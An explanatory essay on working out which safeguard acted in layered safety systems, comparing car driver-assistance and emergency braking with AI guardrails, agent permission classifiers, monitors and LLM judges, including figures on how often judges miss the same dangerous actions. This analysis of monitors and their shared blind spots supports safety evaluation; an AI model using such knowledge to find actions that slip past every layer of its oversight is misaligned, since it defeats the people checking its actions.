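# Which safeguard acted? How layered AI safety systems are misread, and what records would settle it

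## What does it mean to say which safeguard acted?

Layered safety means putting several safeguards, or layers, between a hazard and the harm it could cause, so that a mistake in one need not hurt anyone. Engineers use it in cars, and AI companies use it around their models, usually under the name defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards arranged in sequence, so that if one fails, the others may still succeed. The primary layer is meant to handle a hazard first, and a fallback layer is meant to act when an earlier layer fails or gives up control. Layer attribution means saying which layer acted, and whether the layers before it failed, gave way to a human override or never had the chance to act.

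It can be hard to say which safeguard acted, even for someone who was there. Take a driver travelling at 72 km/h with a Level 2 system on, so the car steers and controls its own speed while the driver supervises. A stalled van comes into view. The car brakes hard, the driver's foot goes to the pedal at about the same moment, and the car stops a few metres short. Afterwards the driver cannot say what stopped it. It may have been the Level 2 system, the driver's own foot, or automatic emergency braking (AEB), a separate function that brakes when it predicts a collision. The feel of the pedal is little help because, according to *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a page of Tesla's Model S manual, the pedal moves down abruptly when AEB brakes, and AEB may brake while the driver is already pressing.

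A similar case occurred in Washington, DC, in July 2016. A pedestrian in dark clothes stepped in front of a Model S at night, a warning sounded, and the car braked before the driver could, stopping inches away. The driver wrote to thank Tesla for Autopilot, its Level 2 system. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot reportedly prevented serious injury* names Autopilot in its headline, but the article attributes the braking to AEB and suggests that the steering and cruise features were off. The Register's *Tesla's Model S autonomous mode may have saved a life* (2016) credits "autonomous mode". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the car's logs confirmed the driver's account. Nobody doubted that the car had braked, but people reading the news coverage could easily have credited the wrong system.

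A chatbot's user may also be unable to tell which safeguard acted. Suppose someone asks for something dangerous and gets the reply "I can't help with that". The model may have written this because of its training, which makes it a model refusal. Or a guardrail, a filter outside the model, may have blocked the request and sent a stock reply. In the systems that *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested, the model never receives a blocked request, and the user gets the guardrail's fixed text instead of the model's answer.

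### The layers in a vehicle

Most discussion of automated cars relies on six levels from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard written by an engineering body. (The international edition is due for revision, but the 2021 text still stands.)

| Level | What the system does | Who takes over when it cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
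| 0 | Warnings and momentary interventions only | The driver, who is driving throughout |
| 1 | Steering or speed | The driver, who supervises |
| 2 | Steering and speed | The driver, who supervises |
| 3 | All the driving, under limited conditions | A person who must respond to a request to intervene |
| 4 | All the driving, under limited conditions | The system itself |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a person could drive | The system itself |

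A system at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system, or ADS. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's cars as the current example of Level 4. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the driver's job at Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." The levels describe roles, and SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. Knowing a car's level is therefore not enough to determine whether the human layer was working.

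AEB is Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment and does not take on the driving. NHTSA describes it as a system that brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver has not braked hard enough. In 2024 the agency required it on new light vehicles by September 2029, though *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) now describes that date as uncertain. In a car with a Level 2 system, AEB is a fallback layer behind both the system and the driver. In a car with an ADS, SAE International counts collision avoidance as part of the ADS. The same hard stop can therefore come from a fallback layer in one car and the primary layer in another. The layers may also not be physically separate, since driving automation can share processors and code with the car's other systems.

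Several of the remaining layers are people. The driver of a Level 2 car can override the system by giving an input that takes precedence, though the system may stay on. Either the system or a person can initiate a disengagement, which ends automated control. Companies testing a prototype ADS on public roads often put a trained test driver behind the wheel. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* uses the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver".

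A car with nobody at the wheel may have a remote assistant, who gives advice but does not drive. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. A person who brakes or steers from a distance is a remote driver. When conditions exceed what an automated driving system (ADS) can handle, AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, expects the ADS to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a safe stop. At Level 3, the person in the driving seat may have to do this instead, after a request that leaves at least several seconds to respond.

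### The layers around an AI model

The layer closest to the answer is the model's own training, in which developers teach it to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, treats this training as the first line of defence and external safeguards as the second.

Guardrails belong to the external group and can act before or after the model. An input guardrail checks the request before the model gets it, so if it blocks the request, nobody learns whether the model would have refused. An output guardrail checks what the model has written. If it blocks the answer, the discarded text may still exist as evidence of how the model responded.

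AI agents need further layers because, besides writing text, they edit files, run commands and call other software. Permission rules determine which of these actions are allowed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a rule can allow an action, deny it or prompt the user. When several rules match, the most restrictive one applies, and when there is no rule, the system prompts the user.

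The layer that makes this decision can change while the product keeps its name. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists a sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, and a requirement that the user explicitly approve file edits and commands. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives "auto" as the normal starting mode. In that mode, according to *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, a classifier decides on each action without asking the user, and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the environment the user has declared. A blocked command, which usually pointed to a person's decision in the older arrangement, therefore points to software in auto mode.

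*Ajar* also contains a clear case of a layer that never had the chance to act. The researchers tested whether the classifier would stop certain actions, but the agent sometimes didn't attempt them, so those actions never reached the classifier. The researchers left these cases out of the classifier's score. That seems right, because although no harm came of them, they don't show whether the classifier would have stopped the actions.

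Monitors check users' conversations, a model's internal computations or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) for signs of trouble. Some trigger an immediate block. Others lead the developer to close an account later, so the monitor has acted, but only after the answer that triggered it was sent. Human reviewers approve or reject what a system proposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they are prone to automation bias, a tendency to trust automated systems without enough scrutiny, so a recorded approval is weak evidence that anyone looked closely.

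### Four questions about one stop

Someone who asks which safeguard acted may want to know which layer acted first, which layer changed the outcome, whether the primary layer failed, or what would have happened without a given layer. People often treat these as one question. The stop in front of the stalled van shows why they should be kept separate. This is easiest to see with a complete set of numbers, which the driver did not have, so the numbers here are invented.

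The car is moving at 20 metres per second and the van is 48 metres away. The Level 2 system begins to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared. One second later the driver presses the pedal and the braking rises to 5. Half a second after that, AEB raises it to 9, which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. The car covers 19 metres in the first stage and a little over 8 in the second. It then needs v²/2a metres to stop, where v is its speed and a is its rate of braking, which is about 13 metres. It stops after about 41 metres, 7 metres short of the van.

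The timestamps show that the Level 2 system acted first, but that explains little about the rescue, because the car would have needed 100 metres to stop at the system's gentle braking rate.

One way to find out which layer changed the outcome is to remove a single layer's restraining effect and leave the other layers unchanged.

| Braking taken away | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stops 7 metres short |
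| Level 2 system | Stops less than 2 metres short |
| Driver | Stops 4 metres short |
| AEB | Hits the van at about 21 km/h |

On this test AEB made the difference between a stop and a crash. The other two layers only changed the margin.

The primary layer may not have failed, even though AEB acted. If the Level 2 system was meant to deal with the van first, it did not do enough. But SAE International reserves "system failure" for a malfunction that keeps a system from reliably doing its share of the driving, and it excludes temporary lapses at Levels 1 and 2 that come from a system's design limits. A Level 2 system that brakes too gently for a stalled van because it was designed that way has not failed in that sense. One could also argue that the supervising driver was the primary layer all along, and this driver did respond, a second after the system. We can conclude from "AEB acted" only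 that the braking until then was too weak, or that AEB calculated that it was.

It is harder to determine what would have happened without AEB, because the driver might have behaved differently. The table applies only if the driver's foot would have stayed where it was. If the driver had instead noticed that the car was not slowing enough and pressed the brake pedal all the way down two seconds after the Level 2 system began to brake, the car would have stopped 4 metres short of the van. AEB changed the outcome given what the driver actually did, but the car might not have crashed without it. No recording of the event can show which would have happened, because the driver never had to make the choice. The driver in Washington acknowledged this uncertainty, writing, "I am not sure if I would have been able to stop".

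The same distinctions hold for the chatbot. When an input guardrail blocks a request that the model would have refused anyway, the guardrail acted first, but the model did not fail and the guardrail did not change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues are careful to say that their figures divide up the refusals a system emits, not the harm it prevents. An outside observer who sees only a refusal or a safe stop cannot tell which of several such histories produced it. The term masking refers to this loss of information.

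### Who can see what

The driver or user usually sees the least. A driver feels the car slow down and may notice a warning. A Tesla, for example, displays a message and sounds a chime when AEB brakes. From these signs the driver can tell that AEB helped slow the car, but not by how much. A chatbot user often sees only the final text.

Manufacturers and developers can see more if they recorded what happened and can retrieve the record. After a 2016 crash in Pennsylvania, the driver of a Tesla Model X said that Autopilot had been on. Tesla had no reason to believe this, but Jalopnik's *Musk: Autopilot Was Off In PA Tesla Model X Crash* reports that the company could not be sure until it had physical access to the car's logs. According to Musk, the logs showed that Autopilot was off. Other carmakers may know even less. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that many Level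 2 systems record little about whether they were engaged, and that a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts it.

Regulators mostly see what companies send them. NHTSA requires companies to report even information they haven't verified or don't agree with, so early reports can be incomplete. Companies that signed the European Union's AI code of practice have committed to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which also depends on what the companies notice.

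Investigators arrive after the event but can obtain the underlying data. Habib did so for NHTSA in *Investigation PE 16-007*, after a Tesla hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and the Tesla's driver died. The car's data showed that Autopilot was on, that automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver neither braked nor steered. Habib could account for every layer because the car kept the data. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, argues from its own cases that data recording should be required.

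Evaluators, who test a system on purpose, can run it themselves. Zhang and colleagues knew the exact sentence their guardrail used, so they could count its blocks by searching for that sentence, which an outsider who does not know the wording cannot do. But evaluators see only the cases they chose to try, and a driver or user who wants to know why one particular stop or refusal happened still depends on whoever holds the record of it.

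## Why does the outcome not reveal which layer acted?

A regulator who knows exactly how often a two-layer system lets harm through, but nothing else about it, can't work out how good either layer is. Most outsiders know even less. If the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the share of hazards that gets past both is the product of their miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule for any number of layers. But many different pairs of miss rates have the same product.

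| Out of 1,000 hazards | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Primary layer's miss rate | 20% | 4% |
| Fallback layer's miss rate | 10% | 50% |
| Primary stops | 800 | 960 |
| Fallback receives | 200 | 40 |
| Fallback stops | 180 | 20 |
| Harms | 20 | 20 |

Both systems let through 2% of hazards, but system A's primary layer misses five times as many as system B's.

The two columns could also describe one car before and after a software update. If the update made the driving system worse and AEB better, the car could go from column B to column A with no change in the number of crashes. Harms can even fall while the primary layer gets worse. If its miss rate rises from 4% to 10% while the fallback's drops from 50% to 10%, harms halve from 20 to 10, but 100 hazards get past the primary layer instead of 40. If mud then covers a sensor that only the fallback uses, all 100 become harms.

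### When the layers miss the same hazards

The product rule breaks down when whatever defeats one layer tends to defeat the other. Fog might do this to a driving system and an AEB function that rely on the same camera. The harm rate is then the primary layer's miss rate multiplied by the fallback's miss rate *among the hazards that the primary missed*, which may be much higher than its miss rate overall. In terms of the correlation φ between the two layers' misses, with miss rates m₁ and m₂:

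harm rate = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

For system A, the square root is 12%. A correlation of 0.3 therefore raises the harm rate from 2% to 5.6%, or 56 harms instead of 20. In the worst case, the primary layer misses everything that the fallback misses, and there are 100 harms. So calculating the harm rate requires knowing how the misses overlap, as well as both miss rates.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different safeguards for AI agents missed the same actions. One layer was a set of 174 rules that search a proposed action for suspicious text. The others were judges, language models that read the action and return a verdict. Yang tested them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of those 560 and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4%, close to the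 actual 1.3%, or 7 actions. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions.

Those 29 came from the 59 dangerous actions that the first judge let through, so the second judge missed about half of the actions it was needed to catch, compared with about a tenth of all dangerous actions. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, each with the pair's average miss rate (a geometric mean). By that measure, the two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 layers, and the rules and a judge to about 2.

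Yang claims only that the data showed no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, not that the two layers are independent. Nobody was trying to beat the safeguards, and an attacker might look for actions that both layers miss. It is also unclear why the judges miss the same things. Some actions may be hard for every judge, but Yang's estimates of how much this explains range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. The problem could grow, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

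Overlap can also hide an improvement. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud computing, the rule layer's own miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%. But the extra rules caught nothing that had previously got past both the rules and a panel of three judges, so the improvement would not have shown up in a record of only what got through the whole stack.

### What later layers never receive

You can't judge a layer in a sequence by how many hazards it stops, because it never receives the ones that earlier layers blocked. This effect is called sequential truncation. In system A, the primary layer misses 1% of hazards and the fallback misses 10% of those it receives. Out of 1,000 hazards, the fallback receives 10 and stops 9, while the much weaker fallback in system B stops 20.

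The number of hazards a layer stops also depends on its position. In system A, the first layer stops 800 hazards and the fallback stops 180. If they swap places, the former fallback stops 900 and the other layer stops 80, though neither layer has changed and the total is still 980. A guard share, which is a guardrail's blocks divided by all refusals, depends on position in the same way.

A better measure is the fraction of hazards a layer stops out of those it receives. However, this measures the layer only on cases the earlier layers missed, which may be unusually hard or easy for it. Yang's rule layer caught 87% of dangerous actions when tested alone. With the same rules, it caught 22 of the 26 that one panel of three judges had missed. Behind each of the other three panels, it caught 3 of 5, though with only five cases the lower rate could easily be luck.

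The 26 shrank to 5 because of one judge, which often answered "review", meaning that a person should decide. Yang's main count treats a review as a catch, which means the judge missed only 1.4% of dangerous actions. If a review doesn't count as a catch, it missed 9.8%. The right figure depends on whether a human reviewer is there, so part of the credit given to this judge belongs to the reviewer, a layer that Yang did not test.

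### Masked failures in reliability statistics

Engineers have a similar problem with hardware. When a computer breaks down, replacing a whole circuit card is often cheaper than finding out which part on it failed. The repair log then records when the failure happened and which parts may have caused it. Usher and Hodgson (1988), in *Maximum likelihood analysis of component reliability using masked system life-test data*, call such failures "masked" and show how to estimate component reliability from these records.

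In 1984, Miyakawa solved the simplest case, a machine with two parts that stops when either one fails. Suppose engineers trace n₁ failures to the first part and n₂ to the second, and leave another n₁₂ unexplained. If T is the total running time, the machine's estimated failure rate is (n₁ + n₂ + n₁₂)/T, which can be calculated without knowing the cause of any failure. To divide this rate between the parts, Miyakawa's method splits the unexplained failures in the ratio n₁ to n₂. Usher and Hodgson extended the analysis to three parts.

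Estimates of how a total failure rate divides between parts are much less reliable than estimates of the total. *Bayes Estimation of Component-Reliability from Masked System-Life Data* (Lin, Usher and Guess, 1996) simulated 30 two-part machines whose parts had true average lives of 12 and 15 units of time. When the cause of every failure was known, the estimates were 13.1 and 15.0. When 70% of the causes were hidden at random, they were 17.5 and 11.7, so the worse part looked like the better one. The estimated total failure rate was the same in both cases, but ten known causes were too few to divide it reliably between the parts.

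When no failure has a known cause, the data determine only the total failure rate, and any division of it among the parts fits equally well. Lin, Usher and Guess (1993), in *Exact Maximum Likelihood Estimation Using Masked System Data*, had this problem with three parts, where the equations gave some parts failure rates of zero or below. A regulator who knows only the harm rate of a layered system has much the same problem, except that the known quantity is a product instead of a sum. Reliability engineers call layered safeguards a parallel system, which fails only when every part has failed. Rodrigues, Pereira and Polpo (2017), in *Reliability of components of coherent systems*, extend the method to parallel systems and more complicated arrangements, but they still need some failures with a diagnosed cause.

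These methods also need assumptions. The early ones assume that parts fail independently and at a constant rate, and that a failure is equally likely to go unexplained whichever part caused it. The last assumption looks doubtful for safeguards, because AEB braking may be obvious to the driver, whereas gentle braking by a Level 2 system is easy to overlook. Suppose AEB and the Level 2 system each cause 50 of 100 safe stops, and drivers correctly identify 40 of the AEB stops but only 10 of the others. Dividing the 50 unexplained stops in the same ratio credits AEB with 80 of the 100, when the right number is 50. Even a million stops of the same kind would still give 80%. Guttman, Lin and colleagues, in *Dependent masking and system life data analysis*, developed a model for cases where masking does depend on the cause, but an analyst using it has to know or assume something about that dependence.

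A more direct solution is to investigate some of the unexplained cases. *Estimating component-defect probability from masked system success/failure data* (1996) describes a two-stage procedure in which engineers take a sample of masked failures and examine them intensively. They use the results to estimate how often each part is defective and to help diagnose later failures they don't examine. A carmaker could do the same with a random sample of stops, if the cars had recorded enough to examine.

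### When either layer would have been enough

A complete record would end the masking, but people could still disagree about which layer prevented the harm. Under the usual legal test, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred "but for" that act. In the earlier example, the input guardrail blocks a request the model would have refused anyway. Removing only the guardrail or only the model's training would not change the outcome, so by this test neither layer prevented the harm, even though removing both would have let it through.

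Philosophers have studied this puzzle for decades. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, calls it redundant causation and separates two forms of it. In preemption, one cause produces the outcome and another is only a backup. The guardrail's block is an example, with the model as the backup. In overdetermination, there is no reason to credit one cause over the other, as when a driver and AEB both brake fully at the same instant and either would have stopped the car in time. Lewis considers it unclear whether each counts as a cause or neither does. Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that each does.

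The difference is easier to see in equations. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, uses a story in which an assassin poisons someone's coffee while a second poisoner waits in case the first does nothing. The guardrail and the model have the same structure. Let G be 1 if the guardrail blocks the request, M be 1 if the model refuses it, and R be 1 if the user gets a refusal:

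- G = 1
- M = not G
- R = G or M

Changing G to 0 makes M equal to 1, so R is still 1 and the "but for" test finds no cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more flexible test, in which an act can be a cause if the outcome depends on it under certain contingencies. In Halpern's later version, which Fischer explains in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, the contingency has to be something that was actually true. Here the model did not refuse, so M can be held at 0. Changing G to 0 then makes R equal to 0. The guardrail therefore caused the refusal, as most people would have said from the start.

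Fischer's main example, based on a 1928 Alabama lawsuit, is a case where two safeguards failed. A rental company didn't repair a car's faulty brakes, and the driver who rented it never tried to brake before hitting a pedestrian. Repairing the brakes alone would have made no difference, because the driver didn't use them, and pressing the pedal alone would have made no difference, because the brakes were faulty. Both failures are causes under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, and each is part of a cause under Halpern's later one. The legal scholar Richard Wright argued in 2011 that only the driver's failure was a cause, but by 2022 he gave priority to the rental company's failure. Nobody in this debate disputes what happened, but nobody could have learned from the collision alone that the brakes were faulty, because the driver never used them.

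Fischer also discusses a fielder who catches a ball heading for a window. If a second fielder was standing behind, ready to catch it, people usually agree that the first one saved the window. If there was a brick wall behind instead, it no longer seems right to say so. Fischer suggests that this is because we can easily imagine the second fielder missing the ball, whereas the wall was certain to stop it. If that's correct, the credit due to a primary layer depends partly on how reliable its fallback was. But when the primary layer acts first, the event doesn't reveal how reliable the fallback was.

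Some blocked requests leave more evidence than others. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, distinguishes early preemption, where the backup never starts, from late preemption, where the backup is already under way when the other cause takes effect. An input guardrail that stops a request before the model receives it is an example of early preemption. If the guardrail and the model process the request at the same time and the guardrail blocks it first, the developer may still have the model's unfinished answer.

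### Failures that nobody notices

People who run a layered system can be as badly informed as outsiders. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argues this about nuclear and chemical plants in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, under the heading "The Fallacy of the Defence in Depth Philosophy". In his view, people work very reliably when they can immediately see and correct the effects of their mistakes, as drivers do in the Paris rush hour. A plant with many layers of protection often doesn't react to a single mistake. A technician who leaves a backup pump disconnected may get no sign that anything is wrong, so the pump stays disconnected until someone checks it or needs it.

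The longer such faults last, the more likely it is that several will be present at once. If a fallback breaks without warning once every ten years and the operators find the fault within a day, it is out of action about 0.03% of the time. If they take a year to find it, the same fallback is out of action about 10% of the time. This is why Rasmussen expects more benefit from finding hidden errors sooner than from making fewer of them.

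Rasmussen also argues that companies may wear down one protection after another until a single further fault causes an accident. They are always looking for ways to save money and effort, and they are guided by the savings they can see rather than the shrinking safety margin they can't. The psychologist James Reason drew a similar distinction between active failures, which cause harm immediately, and latent failures, which can lie dormant for years before something else triggers them. He developed it from disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry sinking.

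In a car with a Level 2 system, the driver can hide the primary layer's failures. A driver who corrects the steering a dozen times on the way to work arrives safely, and unless the car reports the corrections, the manufacturer has nothing to investigate. But such failures don't have to stay hidden. Rasmussen describes systems in which single faults produce no signal, and wants operators to have visible indicators of how much margin remains. Software can record each time a layer misses something, even when the next layer catches it.

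### Can a system be safe if nobody can apportion the credit?

A serious objection to the argument above is that we can measure a system's safety without knowing which layer acted. A pedestrian has no reason to care whether the driving system or AEB stopped the car. Systems A and B are equally safe as long as nothing about them changes, and counts of hazards and harms are enough to show this. The main reason for having layers is that no individual layer has to be excellent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defends defence in depth on the grounds that no single technique makes AI safe enough. Even Rasmussen accepts that major losses can be very rare in a system whose individual faults are common, if those faults are causally independent.

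Yang's results also support the reply. A layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the others, so a developer choosing between safeguards should test them together. Someone who cares only about the overall result may learn more from one test of the whole stack than from careful scores for each layer.

The total is hard to measure when harm is rare. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a system lets through fewer than 1 hazard in 10,000 takes about 30,000 hazards without a single harm. If the layers' misses are independent, testing each layer separately takes far fewer hazards. About 300 without a miss are enough to show that one layer misses fewer than 1%, and two such layers would together let through fewer than 1 in 10,000. But checking whether the misses are independent requires knowing which layers missed which hazards.

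A good overall record is also weak evidence of how a system will perform after a change. If the fallback stopped working, system A would go from 20 harms to 200, and system B from 20 to 40. New conditions can also make a layer less effective. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the three collections, but 53% in the third, which covered cloud systems and other areas the rules were not written for.

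## How well do drivers know which system is in control?

The driver is often the only witness to what a car's safeguards did, but drivers sometimes don't know which safeguards were on. Researchers call this mode confusion, which means believing that an automated system is in one operating state, or mode, when it is in another.

The idea of mode awareness comes from aviation. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a report for the Dutch road authority by van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), explains that an aircraft's automation has separate modes for climbing, cruising and approaching a runway, and that a pilot may assume the autopilot is managing altitude when it has switched to something else. In 1995 the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods described mode awareness as knowing which automation is active, how well it performs and what it leaves for the person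 to do. Wiener had summed up the confusion in 1989 with questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do that?" A driver who wants to say which safeguard acted has to answer the same questions, with much less training than a pilot.

### What drivers expect of their cars

Some drivers don't know which systems their car has. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars that come with both adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, and lane keeping, which helps with the steering. About 17% said that their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29% said that it had no lane keeping, and some of them were confident in these wrong answers. These drivers are unlikely to credit or blame a system that they don't know is there. The survey could not detect drivers who wrongly believe that their car has these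 systems, because it left out cars that lack them.

Drivers also misjudge what a system does after they intervene. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, asked 838 people to imagine turning the steering wheel while a Level 2 system was on. About 46% said they would then be controlling the speed. The researchers checked the manuals of nine car brands, and in all nine the car would still control the speed. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know". The researchers take this as a sign of confidence, but people can pick an answer in an online survey without being confident in it. Only 229 respondents had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

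Regular users make similar mistakes. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners who used their car's Level 2 system and could find basic information on its display. The owners watched a video of a driver steering gently from one side of a lane to the other and back. At the time, steering like this switched off the lane centring in Tesla's and General Motors' systems but not in Ford's or Nissan's. Most owners of each make thought it would stay on. Another 1,491 people could not find the display information and did not take part, so typical owners may know less than those surveyed.

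### Losing track on the road

Surveys show what drivers expect, but not whether they notice when the system in control changes. For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 people who each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, England. They recorded five cases of mode confusion among four of the drivers, who each time thought Autopilot was on when it was off.

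One driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would take an exit by itself. The driver signalled, asked "will it do it?" and held both hands near the wheel. A small touch on the wheel then switched Autopilot off without the driver noticing, so nobody was steering. When the car didn't take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it". If an interviewer had asked that evening, the driver would probably have said that Autopilot missed the exit.

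Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, found something similar with 16 drivers on a highway in Gothenburg. Three of them accidentally switched off the Level 2 system a total of six times by touching the brake or holding down the accelerator. They eventually noticed from the display that it was off, but didn't understand why. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

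In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020), Wilson and colleagues observed 21 drivers in a partially automated car on a public highway. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, some believed they were using Level 2 automation when the car was only controlling its speed, or was not automated at all. They often found out because a researcher told them or the car did something unexpected. One man realised he was having to steer, and only then saw that the blue Autopilot symbol was missing from the dashboard.

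These studies show that mode confusion happens even to alert drivers who know they are being watched. They don't show how common it is, because the samples were small, the drives were short, and Banks and colleagues prompted their drivers to hand over and take back control more often than they otherwise might have. Practice may help, since the accidental deactivations in Wilson's study came early in the drives, but it may not help enough. Endsley, a researcher who kept a diary of six months with a Tesla, found that mode confusion was the most frequent problem. The cruise control lever was directly below the indicator lever, so the car sometimes sped up when Endsley meant to change lanes.

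Some confusion also goes uncounted, because Banks and colleagues could record a case only if the driver said or did something that revealed it. A slow reaction is weaker evidence of confusion. Van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that it can also come from tiredness or inattention.

### Do displays and sounds help?

*Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2020) found that a short introduction to the instrument display helped people recognise when lane centring was temporarily inactive, but that it made no difference whether the display was simple or complex. The study showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes. Half saw the simple display and half the complex one, and half of all participants received the introduction beforehand.

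Most people without training struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive, according to NOLN's *IIHS Report*, but almost everyone could tell when adaptive cruise control had changed the car's speed. Similarly, Kim and colleagues note that on the road, Wilson's drivers often detected changes in the automation from the car's speed instead of its display. Steering assistance gives drivers fewer cues, since a car on a straight road may feel much the same for a second or two after the assistance ends.

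Drivers can learn a simple rule from a display more easily than they can learn which tasks the car is handling. In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers understanding*, when the display gave no reminder, 82.5% of people understood that they had to keep their hands on the wheel. That figure was 87.8% with an icon and 94.4% with an icon and text. But people still disagreed widely about whether the driver or the car was controlling speed and steering.

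The evidence on sounds is mixed. In Wilson's study, drivers failed to notice an accidental deactivation even though a sound accompanied the visual signal. In the Warwickshire study, the Tesla displayed 20 warnings to hold the wheel. Seven escalated to a sound, which usually got the driver's hands back on the wheel. One driver, however, looked confused by the sound, and the safety driver in the passenger seat had to step in. A sound can therefore get a driver to act without making it clear what the car is doing.

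Even a perfect mode display would not reveal every failure. The simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reproduces a silent failure, in which a car with its Level 2 system on heads towards a motorcycle and will hit it unless the driver intervenes. The driver may know which system is on and still be wrong about whether it has detected the motorcycle.

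### Adaptive cruise control or emergency braking?

There is much less evidence about whether drivers can tell adaptive cruise control from AEB, the two systems confused in news coverage of the Washington stop. Most experiments test whether drivers know a system is on, not whether they know which of two systems braked. The closest example in van der Ploeg and colleagues' review is a driver who thinks adaptive cruise control is slowing the car for traffic when the car is slowing because of a hill.

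Researchers can blur the distinction too. During the Warwickshire study, one Tesla flashed and sounded a collision warning as it approached a stationary car in a turning lane. Banks and colleagues classify this as a collision or AEB warning, but in their caption they credit Autopilot with detecting the hazard. When NHTSA investigated complaints that Autopilot was making Teslas brake for no reason, it asked about adaptive cruise control and, "as relevant", AEB. The agency evidently did not want to assume that only Autopilot's own functions could have caused the braking.

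### The Autopilot crashes

The largest body of evidence about drivers losing track of a system comes from crashes. In June 2022 NHTSA opened EA22002, an investigation into whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. It closed the investigation in April 2024, after examining 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the full breakdown of these crashes.

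| NHTSA's classification | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 |
| Driver's steering inadvertently ended Autosteer | 111 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| Not enough information | 131 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 |
| Involved FSD Beta, a separate Tesla Level 2 system | 75 |
| Other | 37 |

The first three rows cover the 467 crashes NHTSA based its conclusions on, and the other five cover the 489 it set aside. The quality of the evidence varied. For 446 crashes up to August 2022, investigators studied video, vehicle logs and event recorder data. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

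In the frontal collisions, the main problem seems to have been that drivers weren't watching the road. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes, and the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them. At 100 km/h, a car covers almost 140 metres in that time. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or started braking less than a second before impact. Both the Level 2 system and the driver supervising it failed to prevent the crash, but these drivers may have known full well that Autopilot was on.

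The 111 crashes after a steering override are the ones that suggest mode confusion. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC), which manages its speed. Autosteer resists when the driver turns the wheel. If the driver turns it hard enough, Autosteer switches off but cruise control stays on. NHTSA labels these crashes "Cancel AS, keep TACC". The car still maintains its speed without a foot on the accelerator, so a driver who believes that Autosteer is still working may loosen their grip, leaving nobody steering.

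The car can leave its lane quickly after that. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. At 108 km/h, if it points one degree away from the lane's direction, it drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and reaches the line in less than two seconds. NHTSA studied 55 of the override crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

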